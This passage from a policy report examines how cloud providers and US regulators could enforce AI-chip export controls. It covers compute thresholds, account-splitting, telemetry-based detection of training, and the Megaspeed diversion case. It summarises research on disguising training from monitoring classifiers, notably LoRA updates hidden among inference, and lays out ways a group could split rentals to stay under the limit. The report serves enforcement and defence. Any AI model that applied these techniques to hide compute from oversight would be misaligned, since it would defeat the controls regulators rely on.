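| Network traffic | Its volume, timing and destinations | Its content, if encrypted |
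| Power | How hard the chips are working | Which model they are working on |
| Storage | How much data the customer keeps | What the data are |

The provider doesn't ordinarily know the reason for the work, or much about anyone its customer serves. If the startup sold transcription to ten companies through a website hosted elsewhere, the provider would see traffic to the website but nothing about the ten companies.

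The technical detail in usage records also depends on what the customer rents. Large customers often take whole servers and install their own operating system. The provider can then read its network switches and power supplies, but needs the customer's cooperation to read the counters inside a GPU. A provider that rents out virtual machines keeps control of the underlying server, but according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), virtualization hides low-level signals, which can prevent anyone from attributing computing to a particular user.

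### How many chips make 12 million TPP

The remote-access rule's threshold of about 760 H100s would fill 95 eight-GPU servers. Nvidia's newer B200 performs roughly 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000. About 333 B200s, or 42 servers, reach the threshold.

A cloud that sets its internal alarm at 760 GPUs would therefore miss a customer with 500 B200s, who has about 18 million TPP, or one with 400 H100s and 160 B200s, who has just over 12 million. The alarm has to add up TPP across chip types.

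In 2023 Heim and Egan wrote that a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, because chips were scarce. Renting 760 H100s would have meant talking to a salesperson, who might have learned something about the customer. A customer can exceed the BIS limit by ordering well under 512 B200s.

Invoices can also mislead, because customers with different amounts of capacity can be billed for the same number of chip-hours. Renting 500 H100s for 30 days and renting 1,000 for 15 days both come to 360,000 chip-hours. The first customer has 7.9 million TPP at any moment and the second has 15.8 million, so only the second is over the limit. To show that a customer stayed below the limit, a cloud provider needs to record the most capacity the customer had at one time.

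Some rentals are so large that they clearly exceed the threshold, even without metering. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*, citing Tom's Hardware, describes ByteDance's plan to use about 36,000 B200s through the Malaysian cloud operator Aolani. That is more than 100 times the threshold. Careful metering matters most for customers near the threshold and for those who appear to be below it because they rent in several places.

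### One group, several accounts

Suppose a Shanghai group wants to rent 3,000 H100s, which together have about 47 million TPP, or four times the limit. It has several ways to do so.

| Arrangement | What a provider sees | Who could add it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five subsidiaries rent 600 each in one data centre | Five customers with 9.5 million TPP each | The cloud, if it traces all five to one parent |
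| Three resellers take 1,000 each in one data centre | Three brokers with 15.8 million TPP each | The cloud, if the brokers name their customers |
| One subsidiary rents 600 in each of five linked data centres | One customer spread over five sites | The cloud |
| Five subsidiaries rent 600 each from unconnected clouds | One customer with 9.5 million TPP at each cloud | Possibly Nvidia or BIS |

Usage records may reveal a connection between customers that doesn't appear in their ownership documents. Five supposedly unrelated companies might copy the same files to one another, run identical software or log in from the same address. This doesn't prove common ownership, since they could all be clients of one contractor, but it gives the cloud provider a good reason to ask.

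In the last case, no single cloud has the information, and section 744.24 may not require a licence at all. Nvidia could add up the rentals if it recognised the five subsidiaries as one group and if neoclouds do have to submit customer lists with the capacity each customer needs. BIS could ask the clouds for their records if it knew which clouds to ask.

Heim and Egan proposed that American clouds report to the Commerce Department every six months how much computing power they had contracted to each region. A sudden rise in small rentals by companies based in China could then be an early sign that someone was splitting a large job. These totals would be easy to collect, but they would not identify the Shanghai group, whose subsidiaries might be in Singapore. A Malaysian cloud would also not have to report to Washington unless BIS made reporting a condition of a licence.

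### How training differs from inference

Each training step runs data through the model (the forward pass), calculates how each of the model's internal numbers, or weights, contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and then adjusts the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Inference, or running a finished model, needs only the forward pass.

A provider can see signs of these steps without reading any code. When many chips train one large model, they repeatedly exchange data, so the connections between them are busy in a similar pattern across the whole cluster, but little traffic leaves the building. A cluster serving a chatbot sends a steady stream of short replies to many internet addresses, and demand may drop at night. Heim and Egan suggest all of these as indicators. They also suggest looking at the type of cluster, because the chips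 used for inference can be spread over several data centres in small groups.

They were confident that a provider would notice the very largest training runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a US executive order at the time, would have needed about 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost at least $350 million. That argument doesn't apply to the November rule, because 760 H100s working at the same efficiency would need more than ten years to complete such a run. A provider with tens of thousands of GPUs could easily have several customers of that size and not watch any of them closely.

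### Experiments on disguised training

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists reliable workload classification as an open question. Any method would have to keep up with new chips, software and algorithms, and customers might add misleading activity or divide their work to avoid detection. Two experiments from 2026 have made considerable progress on the narrower problem of recognising training.

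Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their random forest classifier, which takes a vote among hundreds of simple decision trees, separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

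In 421 of the runs, the researchers tried to disguise training by slowing the chip down, adding idle time, imitating cryptocurrency mining or mixing training with inference. Over five rounds, they alternately improved the disguises and the classifier. To measure accuracy on unfamiliar disguises, they then trained the classifier without one family of disguises and tested it on that family. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included attackers who had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

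One of those attackers used the disguise that was hardest to detect, which the classifier caught only 43% of the time. The attacker trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which updates a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model, and hid these brief updates among long stretches of inference.

The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training, so a provider monitoring 1,000 GPUs that ran only inference might see about 30 false alarms at any one time. The provider can require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it will then miss more real training.

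The largest tests used eight GPUs in one server. The detection rate for disguised training across several GPUs was at least 99.6%, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that larger jobs are harder to hide because the chips have to communicate. This is plausible, but eight GPUs is far fewer than the startup's 1,000.

All of this assumes the readings are genuine. A cloud provider checking a tenant can often rely on them if it controls the server's operating system. A government checking the provider has a harder job, because the provider could invent readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore want hardware that protects the readings from tampering and signs them.

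In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, rather than using the GPU's own readings, and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They used 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads to build a detector that distinguishes training, inference and other work. It was 97% accurate on models it had not been trained on.

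They then recorded 680 attempts to make training look like inference. Even without earlier examples of a type of disguise, the detector caught three of the four types at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, LoRA mixed with inference, between 48% and 88% of the time. That rate rose to at least 98% when they added a rule that looks for the brief, deep dip in power while a model updates its weights. They designed the rule for this disguise, so someone who knows about the rule may find a way round it.

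The four methods of disguise reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. At the upper end, a customer would need more than three times as many chips to finish in the same time, which could put the customer over the BIS threshold. But a probe on the power cable requires somebody in the data hall, and probably continuous monitoring on site. A regulator might manage that at a few very large data centres, but hardly at every neocloud with 100 servers.

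Both experiments address whether a customer is training a model or running one, which matters little for export control under the November rule. Section 744.24 counts the customer's computing power in either case, and the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions both uses in explaining the section's purpose. Recognising training would help more with the May 2025 policy on training models for military intelligence, if the cloud provider also knew who the model was for.

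### Evidence for the recommender exemption

The November rule requires someone to classify a workload when a Chinese company claims the exemption for commercial recommender systems. These systems are AI models too. A retailer trains one on purchase records, then runs it to rank products for each visitor. Proof that the chips are training a model or running inference is therefore compatible with the exemption.

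Usage records may show other differences between recommenders and large language models. Traditional recommenders keep enormous tables of users and products in memory and spend much of their time looking up entries, while large language models do more arithmetic. A recommender in service also answers huge numbers of short requests, which rise and fall with the number of shoppers. But many newer recommenders use the same basic design as language models, and chatbot traffic also rises and falls.

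Neither experiment shows whether a classifier could identify recommenders. The only AI models Gargiulo and Kulp tested were language models, and Rahman and Tajdari mention no recommenders when they describe their workloads. A vendor that quoted 98% as the accuracy of a recommender check would have no basis for the figure.

A cloud that wanted to support the claim could combine several kinds of evidence:

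- a separate cluster that can communicate only with the customer's ranking and data servers;
- a log of every program that runs on it, kept where the customer can't edit it;
- traffic that matches the number of people using the shop or app;
- inspections of the models and their training data, at times the customer can't predict.

Inspections need to be fairly frequent, because the exemption depends on the customer using the chips only for the exempt work. If the customer used them to train a chatbot 10% of the time, 22 checks at random moments would have about a 90% chance of catching it. If the customer did so 1% of the time, the same number of checks would have only about a 20% chance.

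A customer's line of business is poor evidence of what its rented GPUs are doing. eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* describes ByteDance's use of AI for recommendations and advertising, as well as for search and assistants. It also cites reports that the company used Nvidia GPUs in Southeast Asian data centres to train Doubao, its family of language models. ByteDance could truthfully tell a cloud provider that it runs one of the world's largest recommender systems, and the provider still wouldn't know what a particular cluster was for. An electricity bill or a signed statement wouldn't establish that either.

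Some work will be hard to classify even with full access. A retailer might use a language model to read product reviews and feed the results into its rankings. The model would be part of a recommender system, but the retailer could also use it to write text. A cloud provider would be wise to ask BIS about such a case before relying on the exemption.

### Records of training that others can check

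Heim and Egan mention a more ambitious approach, proof of training, which would let customers confirm what they had done without giving the provider access to their work. They cite a 2021 design by Jia and colleagues called "proof-of-learning" and a 2023 proposal by Shavit.

In the 2021 design, the customer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and keeps the data and settings used between copies. A verifier picks a few intervals, reruns the training from the copy at the start of each, and compares the result with the next saved copy. Shavit would also have the chips record occasional fingerprints of the weights, which would make it harder for a developer to leave a training run out of its records.

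For the startup in Singapore, this could be excellent evidence. If a verifier repeats part of the run with recordings of Malay and Thai speech and gets the same model, the startup did train a speech model. The price might also be acceptable. Six months on 1,000 H100s is about 4.4 million chip-hours, and repeating 1% of that at Runpod's July price of $4.39 an hour would cost about $190,000.

Repeating the same training on GPUs can give slightly different numbers, so the verifier has to accept a close match, which leaves some room for forgery. A genuine record of one run also doesn't show that the customer did nothing else, so the verifier has to compare the work in the records with the total chip-hours on the bill. If the speech model explains only 3 million of the 4.4 million chip-hours, the startup should be able to account for the rest. Failed experiments and idle time are a normal part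 of AI development and may explain some of the gap, but the startup could also cite them to hide other work.

Inference is harder to document because a busy service handles millions of separate requests that its owner may not want to store. In 2023, Heim and Egan described proof of inference as "yet-to-be-explored".

### Turning off the tap

Heim and Egan preferred cloud access to chip exports because a provider can meter and stop it, whereas someone who imports chips a few at a time can eventually assemble a large cluster that no one else can control. They wanted limits on large rentals by companies on the Entity List, limits the government could extend if new models turned out to be dangerous.

 

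Cutting off a customer works well against inference, because a chatbot goes offline when its servers are shut off, at least until its owner finds another cloud. It works against training only until the training is finished. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a customer can copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about two minutes. If the cloud provider in Johor discovers in the fifth month that the startup has a Shanghai parent company, it can stop further training, but it can't recall the versions of the model that the startup has already downloaded.

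The meter is therefore most useful early on. A cloud provider could release the 1,000 GPUs in stages, for example 200 in the first week and the rest once it had confirmed the ownership documents. This would delay an honest customer by a few days and let a front company do very little computing.

### The same work for a different purpose

Even with the best possible evidence, a verifier who confirms that the startup trained a speech-recognition model can't tell from the training how the model will be used. A bank could use it to transcribe customer calls, and an intelligence agency could use it to transcribe intercepted ones. The training would be identical in both cases, including the number of chip-hours. A model trained to plan a supermarket's deliveries could likewise schedule an army's supplies.

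The military customer may not exist when the model is trained. The startup could sell the model two years later, or publish it for anyone to download and adapt on other chips. No record from the Johor cluster would show either, and the startup's founders might have been truthful about their plans.

Evidence about the purpose of the work comes mostly from outside the data centre, from contracts, investors, research grants and the customer's other clients. Some of the customer's data would also indicate purpose (recordings of military radio, for example, would suggest military work), but the provider doesn't normally look at it.

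BIS avoids part of this problem by exempting recommenders as a type, which makes the exemption easier to apply. But recommenders can serve different purposes. BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI, and software that chooses which videos millions of people see could help spread it.

### How much a provider should look at

Cloud providers sell privacy as well as computing power, and some design their services so that they can't look at a customer's work. AI developers have reason to want that privacy, because their models and data are trade secrets and the cloud provider may be a competitor. Heim and Egan warned that intrusive rules would provoke a backlash from the industry and make American clouds less attractive. As with KYC, they proposed relying on data that providers already had.

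Rahman and Tajdari make a similar case for their nine readings, which include no weights, data or code. This is an advantage, but outsiders can still infer secrets from data that don't contain them. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which outsiders used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights. In other work, researchers reconstructed users' text from records of which parts of a model had handled it. A probe that takes 10 million samples a second could be very useful to an industrial spy.

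The detector works with far less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp found that its accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one sample in 256. An inspector could record at that lower rate, run the detector inside the data centre and send out only the result.

For most customers, a cloud provider has little reason to look beyond peak capacity, chip-hours and ordinary login records. But a Chinese company that wants the recommender exemption is asking to rent unlimited computing power based on how it uses that power, so it is reasonable to expect the company to open its cluster to an independent inspector. If it considers its models too secret for that, it can apply for a licence instead.

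## How attestations fared in export-control enforcement

Most attestations stay in a company's files until somebody has a reason to doubt them. Investigators can then compare a certificate with invoices, customs entries and other companies' records, most of which a cloud's own compliance officer never sees. That comparison can be slow even when several governments are interested, as it was in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026.

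### Where a statement meets an investigator

| Stage | What a company states | What officials can compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence application | Who will receive and use the chips, and for what | Company registers and other agencies' information |
| Licence conditions | That it has kept them, for example by checking its customers | The reports and records that the licence requires |
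| Record-keeping | Nothing new, but it must keep what it collected, generally for five years | The other party's copy |
| On-site end-use check | Where the goods are and who uses them | The goods, if they are there |
| Investigation | Answers to questions | Records from suppliers, banks and foreign governments |
| Entity List decision | Nothing beforehand | No set list of evidence |
| Penalty or prosecution | Its defence | Everything above |

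Companies have the least influence over Entity List decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) explains that these decisions are made by a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate. It says the committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The committee does not have to hear from a company before adding it, so a foreign cloud provider with a full set of certificates may not get to present them until after it has lost access to American chips.

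BIS has only several hundred employees to license and police every kind of controlled export, so it has to choose its cases. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, and that fines in export-control cases are 18 times as high as under President Biden. Six investigations is few compared with the estimated 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, although a single case can involve thousands of servers.

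On-site checks are also slow. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded orders for 6,516 servers in its four largest purchases of Nvidia H100 and H200 machines. An inspector who needed two minutes to find and read each serial number would take more than five working weeks to check them all. If 5% of the servers were missing, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing server. But the inspector would need a list of serial numbers from the supplier to draw the sample, and access to any machine on it.

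If BIS can't complete a check on a company, for example because the company won't take part, it can put the company on its Unverified List. Exporters must then get a signed statement from the company before shipping it even goods that need no licence. The statement is another assurance from a company BIS couldn't verify, but it does commit the company to cooperating with later checks.

### Approval within four days

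Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

A four-day-old company can truthfully state its name, directors, shareholders and plans, but it has no accounts, tax returns or former customers to check those plans against. Nvidia's first approval therefore can't have rested on the company's record, though Nvidia may have known the people involved or done further checks later. A customer that appeared after the October 2022 controls would match one of BIS's red flags for AI chips, but BIS did not publish those until May 2025.

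The US inquiry began in 2024. The joint statement says the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring for chip diversion, but it does not describe the activity. There is no sign that a customer's certificate or a cloud provider's audit report prompted the inquiry.

### What Singapore's police could not check alone

Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025. In *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) says that the police and customs service suspected several companies, including Megaspeed, of false declarations about the purchase of servers. The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether somebody had then sent them to another country, contrary to the companies' declarations.

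A declaration that servers are going to Malaysia is true when they cross the border, but it isn't updated if they leave Malaysia a month later. The ministry says that the Singapore police "could not rely solely on declarations" and needed records from the countries where the servers came from and ended up. They particularly wanted information from Supermicro, the American server builder, but the ministry says the company's cooperation was limited. Singapore raised this with US officials on 7 July 2025 and several times from September onwards, and says it has still received little help.

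The two governments were slow to share information, though each had some of the records the other needed. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, the day BIS came to inspect the company. By then the US inquiry was at least six months old and Singapore's was four months old.

### The records request and the boxes

In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. This was a sensible place to start because a supplier's sales records let investigators count the chips without relying on the customer, though the count may be incomplete for indirect sales.

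Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia's staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence to support the claims of diversion, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). He said that some of the equipment was still in boxes, and that Nvidia's lawyer stopped the shipments when Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the staff inspect some of the boxes.

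The staff's report may have been accurate about the machines they saw. Suppose a hall should hold 1,000 servers, 900 running and 100 in boxes, but 50 of the boxes are empty. An inspector could examine all 900 running servers and find nothing wrong. But if the inspector opened ten boxes at random, the chance that all ten contained servers would be less than 1 in 1,000.

Nvidia was right to give Megaspeed's reluctance to open the boxes more weight than the clean report. A company can have innocent reasons to keep a box shut, such as a warranty seal or an anxious installer, but opening a few would have harmed Megaspeed far less than losing its main supplier.

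It is less clear what Nvidia did with that information. Senator Mike Rounds asked when the company had told the Commerce Department about its decision, and Jensen Huang said he didn't know the details. Nvidia may not have had to tell the department, because BIS's guidance allows an exporter to simply drop a deal that has an unexplained red flag. That protects the exporter, but the customer can take its order to another supplier that hasn't heard about the boxes.

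### The check of 24 June 2025

BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore with local law enforcement officials and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The US departments call the visit an "enforcement action". Singapore calls it a voluntary post-shipment verification, in which a company agrees to have goods checked after delivery. Neither government has published the results.

A visit to Megaspeed's Singapore premises could test its paperwork and its managers, but not whether the servers were still in Malaysia. (When The Straits Times visited the company's Singapore office in October 2025, it saw no signs of activity, according to a photo caption in Cheong and Liang (2026), *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*.)

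Singapore's police also questioned Alice Huang on 24 June and later concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. The ministry describes her as the company's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers. In February 2026 the police decided there was not enough evidence that she had committed offences over the server declarations. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in the country since it began.

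*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's lawyer also played down her importance, telling a White House official that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she made out. The lawyer may have believed this. But a KYC check is supposed to establish basic facts such as who controls a company, and two years after Nvidia approved Megaspeed, its largest customer in the region, people still disagreed about who controlled it.

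The Justice Department took the lead after the June visit. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Commerce Department halted its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators and said a senior Commerce official had agreed. Commerce officials deny that anyone senior told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case.

### More chips after the stop

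Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off, as Stanciuc reports.

Internal records suggest one possible route. *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, describes 110 entries from 2024 and 2025. In July 2025, a month after the stop, Speedmatrix recorded an $804 million order for 249 "computing modules" with GB300 chips, part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The seller was Aivres Systems, a Californian company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US blacklist. Reuters could not establish which of the recorded transactions went ahead, so these may not be the machines Bloomberg traced.

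Aivres is a good example of how little a company's address can show about its ownership. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes one company that is among Nvidia's preferred partners and another, apparently Aivres, that changed its name after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent. A Malaysian buyer that checked only where its supplier was registered would have found an ordinary business in California.

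A "no sell" list works best if it covers everyone who sells the product. Nvidia can refuse to ship to Megaspeed, but a server builder that already has the chips is a separate company with its own customers and compliance files. Nvidia could require its partners to follow the same list and report the final buyer of each server. Its new demand for neoclouds' customer lists wouldn't achieve this by itself, because the neocloud was the final buyer in this transaction.

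### Alibaba's name in the records

The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL (repeated in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*). The records that Reuters reviewed give the report some support, because they repeatedly name Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba-owned company in Singapore, as a customer for computing services.

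The numbers suggest a closer connection than a list of customers would. Two of Speedmatrix's hardware orders match agreements with Apex almost exactly:

| Speedmatrix's order | Agreement with Apex |
| --- | --- |
| 2,248 servers with H200 chips, for $547 million | 2,248 computing modules, for $445 million |
| 249 GB300 modules, for $804 million | 44,820 petaflops of extra capacity, for $1.1 billion |

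In the second pair, the price of about $3.2 million per GB300 module suggests that each module is a full rack of 72 GPUs. Each GPU performs about 2.5 petaflops (2.5 thousand trillion operations per second) at 16-bit precision, so a rack performs 180 petaflops. The 249 racks together perform 44,820 petaflops, which is exactly the amount in the agreement with Apex.

These could be coincidences, but probably aren't. It looks as if Speedmatrix ordered particular machines to fill particular orders from Apex. The deposits suggest this too. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems, both with Blackwell chips. That is about $3.45 million each, more than Speedmatrix agreed to pay for each GB300 rack before extra components. Tenants don't usually put down a deposit equal to the price of the building. If Apex paid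 these sums, it was financing much of the hardware it would rent. (Reuters warns that the entries include amendments and overlapping transactions.)

None of this proves a violation. Before 19 November 2026, US export rules generally did not stop a cloud provider in Malaysia from renting computing power to a Chinese company, and much of this business was lawful. But matching orders and large deposits would help BIS argue that Speedmatrix had bought the chips for a Chinese company, a purchase that already required a licence. Speedmatrix could reply that it owned the machines, kept them in Malaysia and only rented out their computing power. Reuters could not establish whether the companies had obtained any licences they needed, or who ultimately used all the equipment.

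If Speedmatrix had signed an end-use certificate saying it would install the servers in Malaysia and use them to sell cloud services, the certificate might have been true and still omitted the most important fact, who the end customers were. The records also contain about $300 million in cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's own Singapore and Malaysian companies. Under such an agreement, Speedmatrix could truthfully name its sister company as the customer. Anyone relying on that answer would have to ask who the sister company's customers were.

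A comparison of buying-side and selling-side contracts revealed Apex's role. Any outside auditor with access to both could have made it. The agreement for 44,820 petaflops comes to about 717 million TPP, roughly 60 times the limit in the remote-access rule, so the auditor would not have needed to measure computing power very precisely.

### The seven firms on the Entity List

BIS announced on 23 November 2026 that it was adding seven companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) names Megaspeed International, Apex and Swiftdata in Singapore; Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International, listed under Malaysia; and Megaspeed (Thailand). Exporters now need a licence to supply them with anything covered by the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

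BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but it did not find that any diversion had happened. Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted advanced chips subject to US export restrictions and says it will take legal action to protect its rights. There were no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed when BIS listed it.

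Alibaba's denial and the New York Times report can both be true, since a company can rent computing power in Johor without moving chips to China. The more serious allegation is that the chips themselves reached Shanghai. According to Free Malaysia Today, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up in Shanghai. Location checks on the Johor servers would help test that allegation.

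Factors other than the evidence also seem to have delayed the decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, reports that four departments had wanted the listing for months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "commerce has the pen", meaning that the Commerce Department writes the listings. A majority vote is of little use to the other departments while Commerce, as chair, controls the drafting. For 17 months after Nvidia's stop, other suppliers checking the Entity List would have found no warning about Megaspeed. A clean sanctions screening result during that time was accurate, but it reflected how slowly Washington acted more than anything about the company.

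At least two of Megaspeed's subsidiaries may still be unlisted if the group hasn't changed since its 2024 accounts. Cheong and Liang report that those accounts showed seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. The list contains at most five of Megaspeed's affiliates apart from Apex. BIS's suspended rule on majority-owned affiliates would automatically cover the unlisted subsidiaries if it returned on 10 January 2027. Alibaba is not on the list, and the rule would not cover it, because the rule applies only to businesses that a listed company owns.

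For its own attestation, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and independently verify its export compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). This could be useful if the firm matches serial numbers against suppliers' records, opens the boxes and publishes its method. But Megaspeed is paying for the work, and a census would show only where the GPUs are in late 2026. To establish where they were in 2025, or who used them, the firm would also need the access logs and customer contracts.

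### Lies to suppliers, and customers who didn't hide

Singapore has had more success with a different kind of case, though the results are charges, not convictions. Between February 2025 and July 2026 it charged four people and four companies with offences that include fraud by false representation in the purchase of servers. Each offence carries a prison term of up to 20 years. The Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026) announces further charges in November.

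Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors can't charge someone merely for breaking the EAR. But a buyer who lies to a server supplier about who will use the machines may be committing fraud under Singapore law, and a signed end-use certificate then becomes central evidence. American certificates are therefore probably more useful in Singapore than in a country with no comparable offence.

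US prosecutors have used false paperwork as evidence that a defendant meant to evade export controls. In the case against the operators of ALX Solutions, the company had also failed an end-use check. In such cases, the certificate recorded a claim that an inspector or prosecutor could test, although it didn't prevent the alleged shipment.

ByteDance reportedly arranged to use a very large cluster in Malaysia through the cloud company Aolani. Renting to a Chinese customer was generally lawful, so neither company had to pretend that ByteDance was Malaysian. A KYC check would have identified the customer correctly, and the cloud could have served it anyway. Under the remote-access rule, a service of this size now needs a licence unless it qualifies for the recommender exemption. Companies that had no reason to hide their owners now have one, so past honesty about ownership may be a poor predictor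 of how honest customers will be in 2027.

### Landlords, lenders and the Malaysian government

The landlords in Megaspeed's records had a lot of money at stake. A May 2025 entry describes a seven-year agreement with YTL for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity, worth $897 million and backed by a $300 million bank guarantee. That capacity is almost ten times the level at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny of a data centre.

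The guarantee would cover a little over two years of the average rent. It protects the landlord if the tenant stops paying, but it gives the landlord no information about the tenant's customers and may even make the landlord less inclined to ask about them. If Megaspeed lost its business because of the listing and the landlord claimed on the guarantee, the bank would have to recover the money from a blacklisted company.

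YTL Power denied helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs and said it complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026). That could be true even if Alibaba used the machines, because a landlord that supplied only power, cooling and floor space may have had no legal duty to find out who was using them.

DayOne, another data-centre company, cut ties with Speedmatrix after the listing, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). The listing gave landlords a simple reason to act, which two years of increasingly suspicious facts had not done. A board can approve ending a lease much more easily because a tenant is on a government list than because some boxes were shut.

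Once it had the names, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority quickly prepared to notify every data-centre operator of the listing and advise them to avoid the seven companies. The country had 55 operating data centres in November, so the message was easy to deliver. The advice goes further than the Entity List, which restricts the supply of controlled goods but does not forbid a Malaysian landlord from renting space to a listed company.

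BIS put PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia on its list, but Malaysia's trade ministry said that the company was not Malaysian and did not operate or rent a data centre there. Tan identifies it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. A landlord checking an Indonesian tenant will still find the company if it searches by name, but may miss it if it filters the list by country first.

Malaysia had strong reasons to respond. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns in the remote-access rule that it may downgrade a country's status under US export controls for tolerating evasion, and may blacklist foreigners who take part. The ministry had sent officials to data centres that Speedmatrix occupied, but described those visits as regular monitoring. A company can easily present a routine visit as proof that the government has cleared it.

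Lenders have a similar problem to landlords, and their collateral can also lose value. Stanciuc points out in the article on the blacklist that listed companies struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already have, so a lender that seized Speedmatrix's GPUs could find them harder to maintain and sell than it had assumed. Megaspeed's records also include a $122 million lease from Bridge Data Centres. Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase added chip-rule terms to a possible loan for Bridge in November, but such terms help only if the landlord knows what its tenants are doing. Lenders should therefore ask for a right to see the tenant's large customer contracts, and compare them with its hardware orders.

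### A multiplier for BIS, or cover for sellers

Supporters of attestations argue that BIS can't visit every data centre, so it needs companies to do some of the checking. Egan and Heim make this argument for cloud providers, which can see patterns in large rentals that officials can't. Nvidia's conduct in June 2025 offers some support. Its staff visited the buildings, its lawyer noticed the problem with the boxes, and it stopped selling to Megaspeed well over a year before BIS acted. A small agency would have struggled to do this at every large customer in Southeast Asia.

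Critics see the same compliance work as cover for continuing to sell. At the December hearing, Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senator Pete Ricketts questioned Huang's credibility and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board.

Critics worry about attestations like the one in the written testimony *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), where Nvidia's chief executive said he believed the company "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China. This attests to Nvidia's beliefs, so it would be true even if several customers had diverted chips without Nvidia noticing. A seller making such a statement has some incentive not to look too closely, although the ban on self-blinding limits how much it can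 ignore. Huang also told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone and that government and industry had to work together.

The critics are right about that incentive, but getting rid of attestations would leave BIS with fewer records without giving it more inspectors. BIS could make better use of what companies already know by requiring a supplier that stops selling to a customer over an unresolved red flag to report this within, say, five working days. The report need not accuse anyone of a crime. Under such a rule, BIS could have learned about the unopened boxes in June 2025, before Speedmatrix recorded its next $804 million order.

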